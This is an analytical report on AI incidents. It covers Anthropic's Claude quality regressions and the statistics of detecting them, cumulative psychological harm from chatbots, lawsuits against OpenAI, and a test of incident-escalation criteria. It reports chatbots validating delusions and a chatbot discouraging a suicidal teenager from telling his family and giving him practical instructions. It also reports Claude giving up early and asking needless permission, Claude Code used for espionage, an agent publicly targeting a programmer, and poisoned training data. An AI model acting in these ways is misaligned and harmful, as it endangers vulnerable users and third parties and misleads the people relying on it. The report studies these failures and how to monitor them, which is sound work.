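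Privacy rules were another obstacle in 2025. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. The restriction is worth keeping, but it makes responders depend on users who are willing to submit their transcripts.

### How many tests it takes to see a small fault

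An average pass rate could easily hide the routing error. Suppose, using invented pass rates, that Claude passes a test 80 per cent of the time on the right servers and 50 per cent on the wrong ones. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, the average falls by 0.008 × 30, or 0.24 percentage points, from 80 to 79.76 per cent.

To detect such a drop, an engineer compares a group of trials from before the change with a group from after it. She might accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80 per cent chance of catching a real drop (its statistical power). The number of trials in each group is then roughly

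n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the drop written as a fraction, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With d = 0.0024, she needs about 436,000 trials in each group. At the peak, when 16 per cent of requests went astray, d is 0.048 and about 1,090 are enough. The share is twenty times larger, so the test needs only a four-hundredth as many trials.

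The formula assumes independent trials, two fixed pass rates and a single comparison (repeated monitoring against a baseline needs different limits). It also uses the spread of results at an 80 per cent pass rate for both groups. Using each group's own spread raises the figures slightly, to about 438,000 and 1,180. Sticky routing would raise them further, because trials from one session tend to reach the same server and so are not independent.

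Running more trials doesn't help if the tests bypass the fault. Tests sent directly to a correctly configured server can't be misrouted, so they would keep passing 80 per cent of the time. Tests have to take the same route as customers' requests. Alternatively, engineers can test each group of servers separately, where the gap in pass rates is the full 30 points and a few dozen trials would reveal it. But they would have to think of sending short requests to servers that aren't supposed to receive them.

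Sample size explains less of what went wrong in 2026. By the same formula, detecting a three-point drop from 80 per cent takes about 2,800 trials in each group, which Anthropic could surely have run. The first set of tests showed no drop but a broader set did, so the choice of tasks probably mattered more than their number.

Outsiders had much less data. On 12 April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for made-up answers, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent, and the claim spread widely. VentureBeat reported that Paul Calcraft, an independent researcher, had pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score fell only from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent.

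### Users as the first detector

In both years, users still noticed something wrong before Anthropic's tests detected it, because each user sees their own results rather than an average. Somebody stuck on a faulty server gets a run of bad answers and can compare them with the answers they got for the same work a week earlier. However, nobody can say how many of the complaints in early August 2025 were caused by the routing error. Users complain about declining quality all the time, and they often turn out to be wrong, as Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

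The most thorough complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group. On 2 April 2026 she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She argued that Claude had reasoned less since February and had begun editing code before studying it. According to TechRadar, her team's checks had found Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission about ten times a day since early March, up from zero.

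Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked her but disputed her main conclusion. He said a February change she had cited only hid Claude's reasoning from the screen and did not reduce it. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to "adaptive thinking", introduced on 9 February, which lets the model adjust how much it reasons.

Other users' evidence raised doubts about adaptive thinking, the newer feature. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, reported reading five transcripts that a user had submitted. The sessions had run at high effort throughout, so the default effort level wasn't to blame. Claude had invented details on exactly the turns where it did no reasoning, and Cherny suspected adaptive thinking was the cause. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention the feature. Five transcripts are weak evidence, but if adaptive thinking did contribute, the decline began before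 4 March and the official list of causes is incomplete.

Users were better at noticing a decline than at explaining it. Many suspected Anthropic of weakening its models to save computing power, but no public evidence establishes this. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. That denial does not cover its product, and in March the company knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent work from the product in exchange for speed.

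Complaints are also a poor guide to when a failure has ended. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April, yet BridgeMind's claim, VentureBeat's article and a critical article in Fortune all appeared that week. This doesn't refute the dates, because publicity lags behind what users experience. Some users may also have received the fixes late. The 7 April changelog entry that VentureBeat quotes records the return to high effort for business customers and API users, but doesn't mention individual subscribers.

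### The promises of 2025 and the failures of 2026

After the first episode, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguished working systems from broken ones, continuous quality tests on its production systems, and better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. It had already added a test for unexpected characters. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, objected that Anthropic was relying even more on evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time. His objection was reasonable for the compiler bug, which made one function return wrong results. But unit tests wouldn't obviously have caught the load-balancing change, and they missed the deletion bug in 2026.

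The promises suited the faults that had prompted them. According to IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025), a copy of the official notice, a fault degraded a small fraction of Haiku 4.5's answers in November 2025, and Anthropic fixed it in about 20 hours. The earlier routing error had lasted 30 days. This is one case, and the notice omits who found the fault and how easy it was to notice. In 2026 Anthropic could also confirm immediately that the API and the servers were healthy, which suggests it was monitoring them better.

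But the three failures of 2026 were in Claude Code. One was in a default setting, one in the handling of old reasoning, and one in a line of a prompt. A continuous test sent through the API would have missed all three. The broader lesson of 2025 was to test what customers use, and Anthropic seems to have applied it to the servers but not to Claude Code. Many of its staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one.

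Anthropic's new promises address that gap. More staff will use the public build, and the company will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt and gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. It also found that Opus 4.7, given enough of the surrounding code, could spot the deletion bug in review, while Opus 4.6 could not. The promised measures are sensible, but gradual release could make small faults harder to see in overall averages unless Anthropic compares users who have the change with those who don't.

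### What worked, and what an earlier declaration would have required

Containment and recovery went well once engineers knew the cause. They reversed the output corruption, the length limit and the lower effort default with little difficulty, because they could return to an earlier configuration that was known to work. They never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but sensibly rolled back the associated change there anyway. Both postmortems are unusually detailed.

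Anthropic's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the first episode as resolved on 17 September, a day before the routing fix reached all of Amazon's service. In 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a Reddit user claimed that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ treats the claim as confirmed, but the main evidence for it is that the user's workaround improved results, which could have other causes.

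Detection and communication were the weak phases. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) records that Anthropic posted an incident about the Opus models on 29 August 2025, rated it minor, and closed it after about nine hours. That was reasonable for the fault it had found and rolled back. But Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted output for four more days, and the routing error was getting worse that same day. If Anthropic had defined the incident by its symptom, that users were reporting worse answers, it would have had to keep the incident open. It posted its public notice about Sonnet 4 on 9 September, after it had deployed the main fixes.

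To declare an incident earlier, Anthropic would have needed a rule that didn't depend on reproducing the fault. It could have tracked complaints relative to usage and, when they passed a set level, checked every recent change, including routine ones. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the same day as the load-balancing change. Somebody with the authority to reverse that change on suspicion alone could have brought the share of misrouted requests back towards 0.8 per cent while the search for the cause continued. The rule probably wouldn't have worked in early August, when the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones.

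The lower effort default posed a different problem, because Anthropic knew the date of the change and its likely effect from the start. Anthropic had no evident limit on how much dissatisfaction it would accept before restoring high effort, and it took 34 days to do so.

A sensitive rule for acting on complaints will raise false alarms, and some rollbacks will undo useful work. Saying publicly that an investigation is under way has fewer drawbacks. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that on 14 April the company was still declining to answer specific questions on the record. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's early suggestions that nothing was wrong. Anthropic rejects the charge that it wasn't transparent, and it had announced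 the effort change.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need updates during an incident as well as a postmortem afterwards. Updates during an incident matter most to people who run Claude in automated pipelines, where nobody watches the answers arrive and a drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later. A notice in March that complaints had risen and the cause was unknown would have given them a reason to check their results.

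## Psychological harm that builds up across chatbot conversations

People who become deluded or dependent over months of conversation with a chatbot may never complain, because they may not see that anything is wrong, unlike the programmers who noticed that Claude's code had got worse and complained. This harm can build up while the model, its prompt and its servers all stay the same, so there may be no clue to it in the release history. Evidence about how often it happens comes from company estimates, volunteered reports, transcripts and one trial, which all measure different things.

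### How acceptable replies add up

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when she walked into the room. The chatbot answers that this must have felt uncomfortable, which is kind and probably true. The next evening she mentions that one of them has looked at her online profile, and it agrees that the timing is odd. A week later she asks it to put these events in order, and it writes a timeline. By the end of the month the timeline has forty entries, and she asks whether they look like a coordinated campaign. A reviewer who read any one of the early replies would approve it, but together the replies have helped her treat an awkward moment as evidence of persecution.

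Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found this pattern in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used language models to rate and group the conversations so nobody had to read users' chats. In conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the user typically asked for validation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger claim on it. Most groups of such conversations escalated. In one group, over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. It mostly agreed with the user and rarely invented facts.

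Some users grew reliant on Claude to tell them what to text a romantic interest. They sent its wording almost unchanged and came back for the next line, 50 to 100 times or more in one conversation. When users handed over their decisions like this, the risk usually stayed level throughout. A monitor that looks for worsening conversations could catch the escalating suspicions but would miss this reliance, because only the number of requests is unusual.

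### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Long conversations also make a plainly dangerous reply more likely. OpenAI trains its models to direct a suicidal user to professional help. But OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that these safeguards work best in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. The company was still researching how to carry a warning sign from one conversation to the next.

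Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one such case. Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions shortly before he died in April.

Longer conversations would carry more risk even if the safeguards did not weaken. If each reply had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a safety rule (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such reply among n would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for ten replies and 63 per cent for two hundred. A company that tests single replies would record 0.5 per cent however long the conversation.

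OpenAI has since worked on the problem, and in October 2025 it reported that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. That month a team at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised GPT-5's advice but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Both findings can be true, because a model can keep refusing dangerous requests without detecting that the user has become steadily more isolated.

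### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October. The company first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing signs of distress and good and bad replies to them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations for these signs after the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI also measured how often the model's replies fell short, and compared an October update of GPT-5 with earlier models.

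| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in substandard replies in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies against GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on a hard automated test, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

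The signs differ in strength. The first column counts possible signs of an emergency, the user figure in the second counts explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and the third counts potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Some people appear in more than one column. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent was about 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent was 1.2 million.

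These figures measure prevalence, the share of users showing a condition in a given period, not the harm ChatGPT causes. A chatbot that hurt nobody would still have users with psychosis, because some people in any large population have it. If ChatGPT became better at helping people in crisis, more of them might confide in it, which would raise the figures. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how many of these users would have become ill without the chatbot, and how many would have recovered sooner without it.

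A weekly figure also doesn't show how long each person is affected. The total for a year lies somewhere between 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, and about 29 million, if each week brought entirely new people. Cumulative harm depends on that duration, which only a study that follows individuals can measure. OpenAI calls the analysis initial and says the estimates may change materially, partly because a detector for such rare conditions may flag more healthy people than ill ones.

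The claimed improvements are in the model's replies, so they are only weak evidence about users' health. They are probably real, since live traffic, clinicians' reviews and automated tests all showed improvement. But the largest gains were on the automated tests, which OpenAI built on the taxonomies it also used to teach the model. The clinicians, who reviewed more than 1,800 replies, found smaller gains over an older model and agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported the live-traffic improvement as a relative fall without giving the starting rate, as it had also done for sycophancy.

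OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It gives no new prevalence estimates. Applying the October percentages to 900 million users would give 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, but both the users and the model had changed since October.

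### Reports from people who say they were harmed

Unlike the prevalence estimates, case reports describe what happened to people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Serious cases therefore exist, but dividing 50 by hundreds of millions of users would not show how common they are, because reporters learn only of cases that somebody brings to them or that reach the news.

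Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected the reports through a form on its website between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, and the researchers removed duplicates and unusable answers. Of the 185 reports, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners or others. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68 per cent of them. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusional beliefs and that the chatbot had validated those beliefs in 50 of them. More than half of all the reports mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown, and four reports mentioned a death by suicide.

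Everyone in the collection had chosen to report harm, and nobody verified the diagnoses. The reports were also hard to classify. Two raters agreed 70.8 per cent of the time on whether delusions were present, before a third settled their differences. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here was 0.52, which implies a chance agreement of about 39 per cent. The raters' agreement was therefore moderate, roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Other raters might have produced a figure noticeably different from 102.

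Only 86 reports gave a month in which the harm began, and most of those months fell in the second and third quarters of 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-4o's excessive sycophancy in April and introduced memory across chats that month, but also that more people were using chatbots. The form could have produced some of the peak too, because it opened in the middle of the third quarter, and people with recent experiences were probably the most likely to find it and remember dates. The peak is therefore weak evidence that one release caused the harm, though it is a good reason to compare harm with model releases in future.

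Relatives and others mentioned loss of insight more often than the people affected did, by 38 percentage points. They may have been describing worse cases, but a person in the middle of a delusion also has trouble reporting it. A company that relies on user complaints would therefore miss some of the people who most need help. Family members can see the change in the person but usually have no access to the conversations.

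### What transcripts and a trial can show

Sharma and colleagues avoided self-selection by sampling ordinary traffic, about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant chats, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Reality distortion, which covers confirming a delusion or supplying made-up information, was rated severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a hundred million conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those on software.

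The main ratings measure the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found signs of actual belief distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations. They say this is probably a lower bound, since few people return to a chatbot to report a mistake. The ratings are also rough. Human and machine ratings were within one level of each other over 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so a person who had a mildly unhealthy exchange every night for a year would appear as hundreds of mild conversations.

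Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. Two new Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the releases alone don't explain it. Users may have grown more willing to confide, or a different kind of user may have started rating answers. Users also gave riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including conversations in which they had visibly adopted false beliefs, but those who regretted acting on Claude's advice rated it poorly.

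An experiment can in principle separate a chatbot's effects from those of the kind of person who uses it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial behind the warning about heavy use that OpenAI received in March 2025. The trial randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. It measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The assigned conditions made no significant difference. Heavy use was linked to worse outcomes, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the experiment did not control for that.

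The trial does not show that chatbots are safe, because it compared kinds of chatbot use and had no group without a chatbot. It also lasted only four weeks, while the median length of use in Morrin and colleagues' reports was 12 months. If OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis or mania applied to the participants, fewer than one of the 981 would be expected to show signs in a given week. A trial of this size can detect a modest change in average loneliness but could easily miss an effect that puts one person in a thousand in hospital.

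### Detecting risk factors in the chatbot's replies

A company can't run a trial on each update, and it seldom learns what happened to its users. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (November 2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft propose a measure that needs neither trials nor data on user outcomes. It tracks specific behaviours in the chatbot's replies that could plausibly contribute to harm, rather than the user's state of mind. Because one instance means little, a company would count these behaviours over time and look for repetition.

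They chose eight behaviours narrow enough for people to label consistently from a single reply. Four are false claims about the chatbot's nature, namely that it is conscious, has a human life history, has a body or feels emotions. The others concern relationships:

- asking the user to stay because the chatbot needs company;
- presenting itself as a substitute for people;
- promising to agree whatever the evidence;
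- helping to invade somebody else's privacy.

Each definition has exceptions. "I'm happy to help" doesn't count as claiming an emotion.

To create labelled examples for training detectors, the researchers used a language model to write 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios for each behaviour, then ran them on several commercial models. A language model classified each reply three times against each of the eight definitions, and the majority result became the label. This produced 47,062 replies and 373,873 labels, of which only 2.7 per cent were positive. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4 per cent.

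They then compared four detectors on replies labelled by a person and kept out of training. The linear model and the neural network take little compute and work from a numerical summary of the reply's text. The third is the language-model judge itself, which takes a lot of compute to run on every message. The fourth, a cascade, uses the linear model to pick out suspicious replies and sends only those to the judge.

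| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Language-model judge | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | none |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 73% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, recall is the share of real instances that the detector finds, and F1 combines the two. All are averages over the eight behaviours. The cascade did best overall, but every detector did poorly on claims of emotion, with no F1 score above 0.58. Missing a quarter of instances is less serious if the behaviour recurs, because the detector may catch it in a later reply, but it remains serious if the detector keeps missing the same wording.

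The cascade's accuracy on real conversations varied. On a small public set from people whose chats showed signs of delusion, 97 per cent of its flags were correct. On excerpts from Replika, a companion app, an estimated 76 per cent were correct, with a wide margin of error. When used alone, the judge had particular trouble with role-play in the Replika excerpts, because a stage direction about a hug can look like a claim that the chatbot has arms.

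Akpinar and colleagues report that on WildChat, a broad collection of chats with older OpenAI models, the cascade flagged 1.5 per cent of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4 per cent. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, because the cascade flags a reply only if the judge does too, so it should never flag many more than the judge. This matters because WildChat is their closest approximation to everyday traffic.

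The evidence for adding up the flags comes from 705 of the conversations with signs of delusion, containing 6,237 replies. After a flagged reply, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show the same behaviour, depending on the behaviour. These figures exclude privacy violations, which were too rare to measure. Flags could cluster this way even if no conversation got worse over time. For example, if half of the replies in a tenth of conversations were flagged at random, and no replies in the rest were, the overall rate would be 5 per cent, but the chance of a flag right after another would be 50 per cent, ten times higher. The result still supports counting flags per conversation, because it shows that they are concentrated in some conversations.

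A larger gap is that none of the eight definitions directly covers sycophantic validation, which Sharma and colleagues found was the most common way for Claude to distort a user's beliefs. The definitions cover a promise always to agree but not repeated agreement, so the woman with the timeline could get all forty entries without a single flag. This omission follows from the method, because nobody can tell whether "you're right" is harmful without reading what the user said.

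Akpinar and colleagues don't claim to have covered every risk, and they say someone still has to test which patterns predict harm to users. They also don't say how many flags, over what period, should worry a company. Counting flags across months would mean linking one person's conversations, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to measure replies rather than users and to keep results no longer than necessary. For now, the method is better suited to comparing versions of a chatbot than to finding people in trouble. A company that used it before and after each update would at least notice if its chatbot had started asking lonely people not to leave.

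### Putting the lifecycle's questions to this case

Even for one person, the harm has several possible starting dates. Someone might start using a chatbot in January, have it confirm a false belief in June and fall ill in September. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, the median was 12 months of use but only 4 months of symptoms, although the two figures come from different subsets of people. Zane Shamblin, a Texas student, first used ChatGPT for homework, according to PolitiFact, and his family says the conversations became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The release date is known, but he was already using ChatGPT by then, and the change in him came at some point afterwards.

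A starting point is even harder to find for the population as a whole. OpenAI's troubles in spring 2025 are a poor candidate because Raine was already discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, and the risky conversations in Anthropic's data increased gradually on models OpenAI didn't make. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, files the whole pattern as one entry, *Incident 1253*, which combines OpenAI's weekly estimates with reports of hospitalisation and death. The single entry makes the pattern easier to find and cite, but it doesn't give responders a boundary to work with. The harm looks more like a standing condition that continues across a population with no distinct start or end.

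Containment can only be partial. OpenAI can block a reply, pass a sensitive conversation to a safer model or remind all users to take a break. Each measure probably prevents some harm, but none separates the people at risk from other users.

There is also no good earlier version to restore. On OpenAI's own hard test of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies only 27 per cent of the time, and the clinicians thought GPT-4o was worse than the October update. The company's only real option was to build a better model, but that would not undo the harm already done to users. Of the 185 reports, 8 mentioned recovery and 30 described continuing symptoms, though many were too brief to infer much from what they left out.

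Somebody would have to choose an acceptable level before the case could be closed. It can't be zero signs of distress, since some users will always be unwell for other reasons. A limit on substandard replies makes more sense, because OpenAI controls those. But the company warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, so the rate could fall below the limit only because the definition had changed. Rescoring a fixed set of old conversations with each new definition would solve that, but it would mean keeping some very private conversations for years. Even a small set, kept with users' consent, would help.

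### Emergencies that still need an ordinary response

Some events within this long-running problem fit the incident response lifecycle well. When a user says he intends to kill himself tonight, or that he is on his way to attack somebody, the company has a clear sign, an identifiable account and very little time. It needs somebody on duty with the authority to act, and a record of what that person did.

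In August 2025 OpenAI had a small trained team that reviewed conversations involving threats to others. The team could ban the account and might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of concern for privacy, and directed those users to crisis lines instead. It has since begun alerting parents about teenagers in danger, and in February 2026 it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to be notified.

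A court can also intervene in an individual emergency. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account locked until a further hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that she was in immediate danger. Locking the account was a sensible and clearly limited step, although it couldn't stop him from using another chatbot.

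Other emergencies may get no response at all. Tech Observer reported that Paul Hebert, who is suing over harm that he says built up over several months of 2025, alleges that OpenAI failed to respond to four suicide notifications that year. If he is right, ordinary incident response failed, and no method for tracking gradual harm would excuse that. A team can also make the opposite mistake, getting a user safely through one night and closing the ticket without dealing with the months of conversation that led up to it. Each emergency should therefore also count towards whatever the company uses to track the wider problem.

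### The coordinated lawsuits in California

Courts have begun to consider the question of cause that the statistics leave open. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The suits, from several counties, now form a single pretrial proceeding in San Francisco, JCCP 5431. San Francisco Superior Court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes Shamblin's case.

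The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists their main allegations, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological deterioration. OpenAI disputes that it caused the harm. In the Raine case, it blamed the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use", among other things, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It has also asked people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

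By August Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, and that the litigation also names Microsoft as a defendant. Three more suits were filed in San Francisco in October. Two allege psychological manipulation over several months that ended in psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. By 1 December the coordinated proceeding included 33 lawsuits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a local news site.

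On 14 October, eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced their own lawsuits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the states filed separately, though they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages.

The California cases could combine one person's full conversation history with medical records and testimony from people who knew them, which none of the studies does. A court might then be able to say roughly when a user's beliefs changed and what the chatbot had been telling them. But it will learn this only about people who sued, and probably years after the conversations, which is far too late for a company to use as a warning.

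## Ten AI incidents tested against escalation rules

Mandatory reporting is supposed to warn authorities about a growing problem sooner than lawsuits can. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. All such laws rely on escalation criteria, the rules for when a company must report an incident or pass it to a higher authority.

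*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of escalation criteria on ten documented incidents. It argues that current rules miss harm made up of many small cases and ongoing harm with no clear start or end. The argument is largely right, but the test is weaker evidence than it first appears, and some of the paper's legal claims need correcting.

### Eight criteria and three outcomes

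The team wrote its own criteria, drawing on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. It considered 27 candidates and kept eight, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Causation: did AI help to cause the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
2. Scope: does existing law exclude the incident, as it may for military uses?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did somebody steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did its developer lose control of it?
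4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread: do countries have to cooperate to contain it?
7. Irreversibility: will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that other systems share?

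An incident escalates, meaning countries need to coordinate, if it meets the third criterion or if it reaches Level 4 and crosses borders. Less severe incidents that cross borders and revealing near misses get an alert, and countries then share information or offer help. The assessor discards the rest, though a discarded incident may still be serious and a national regulator may have to deal with it.

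| Incident | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Deepfakes | Grok users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, without consent | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers reached 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm | Chatbot users showed signs of mental health crises; some were in hospital or died | Escalate |
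| Coding agent | An agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities stopped a plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military targeting | Israel's army reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| School shooting | OpenAI allegedly didn't alert authorities to a user who later attacked a school | Discard |
| Influence campaigns | Russian military intelligence funded fake news produced with AI | Escalate |
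| Poisoned training data | More than 280 websites fed Kremlin-aligned claims to AI models | Escalate |

### Two incidents, criterion by criterion

The espionage case was quick to assess. The attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, ran Claude Code inside their own control software until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. AI clearly played a part, and no exclusion applied. Gomez and colleagues report that the case then triggered immediate escalation, so nobody had to add up the damage first.

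The case did not clearly meet any of the three conditions for immediate escalation. The attackers were not making one of the listed weapons or stealing model weights. Loss of control is the closest fit, since Claude was doing things its developer forbids, but Anthropic kept enough control to stop the attackers. The case might have qualified for escalation on severity anyway, because the attack targeted infrastructure in several countries.

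The chatbot case is difficult from the first criterion, causation. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI, and Gomez and colleagues concede that nobody can answer this for a single interaction. They pass the case on this criterion anyway, presumably because the chatbots were certainly involved, even if their effect was unclear. No exclusion applies, and none of the conditions for immediate escalation is met.

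The fourth criterion decides the outcome. An assessor would discard a single conversation in which a chatbot agrees too readily, because it would score low on severity. But Gomez and colleagues group the conversations as one incident and judge the combined harm severe enough to pass the fifth criterion. People use chatbots in almost every country, so the case also passes the sixth and escalates.

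Grouping requires a shared root cause. The cause may be technical, contextual, or related to the model's capabilities, and each type has a different time window. A faulty update would be an easy technical cause to name, but the chatbot case covers several companies' products, so its cause has to be broader, such as a general tendency to agree with users. Grouping by a cause that broad could include a great many trivial complaints. A short time window would have the opposite problem, leaving out the early months of harm that took a year to build up.

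### Severity scores that don't match the outcomes

Gomez and colleagues report that the chatbot case and the deepfakes both met the severity criterion after grouping, but that neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine those scores. Under the published rule, a Level 3 incident that crosses borders should get an alert.

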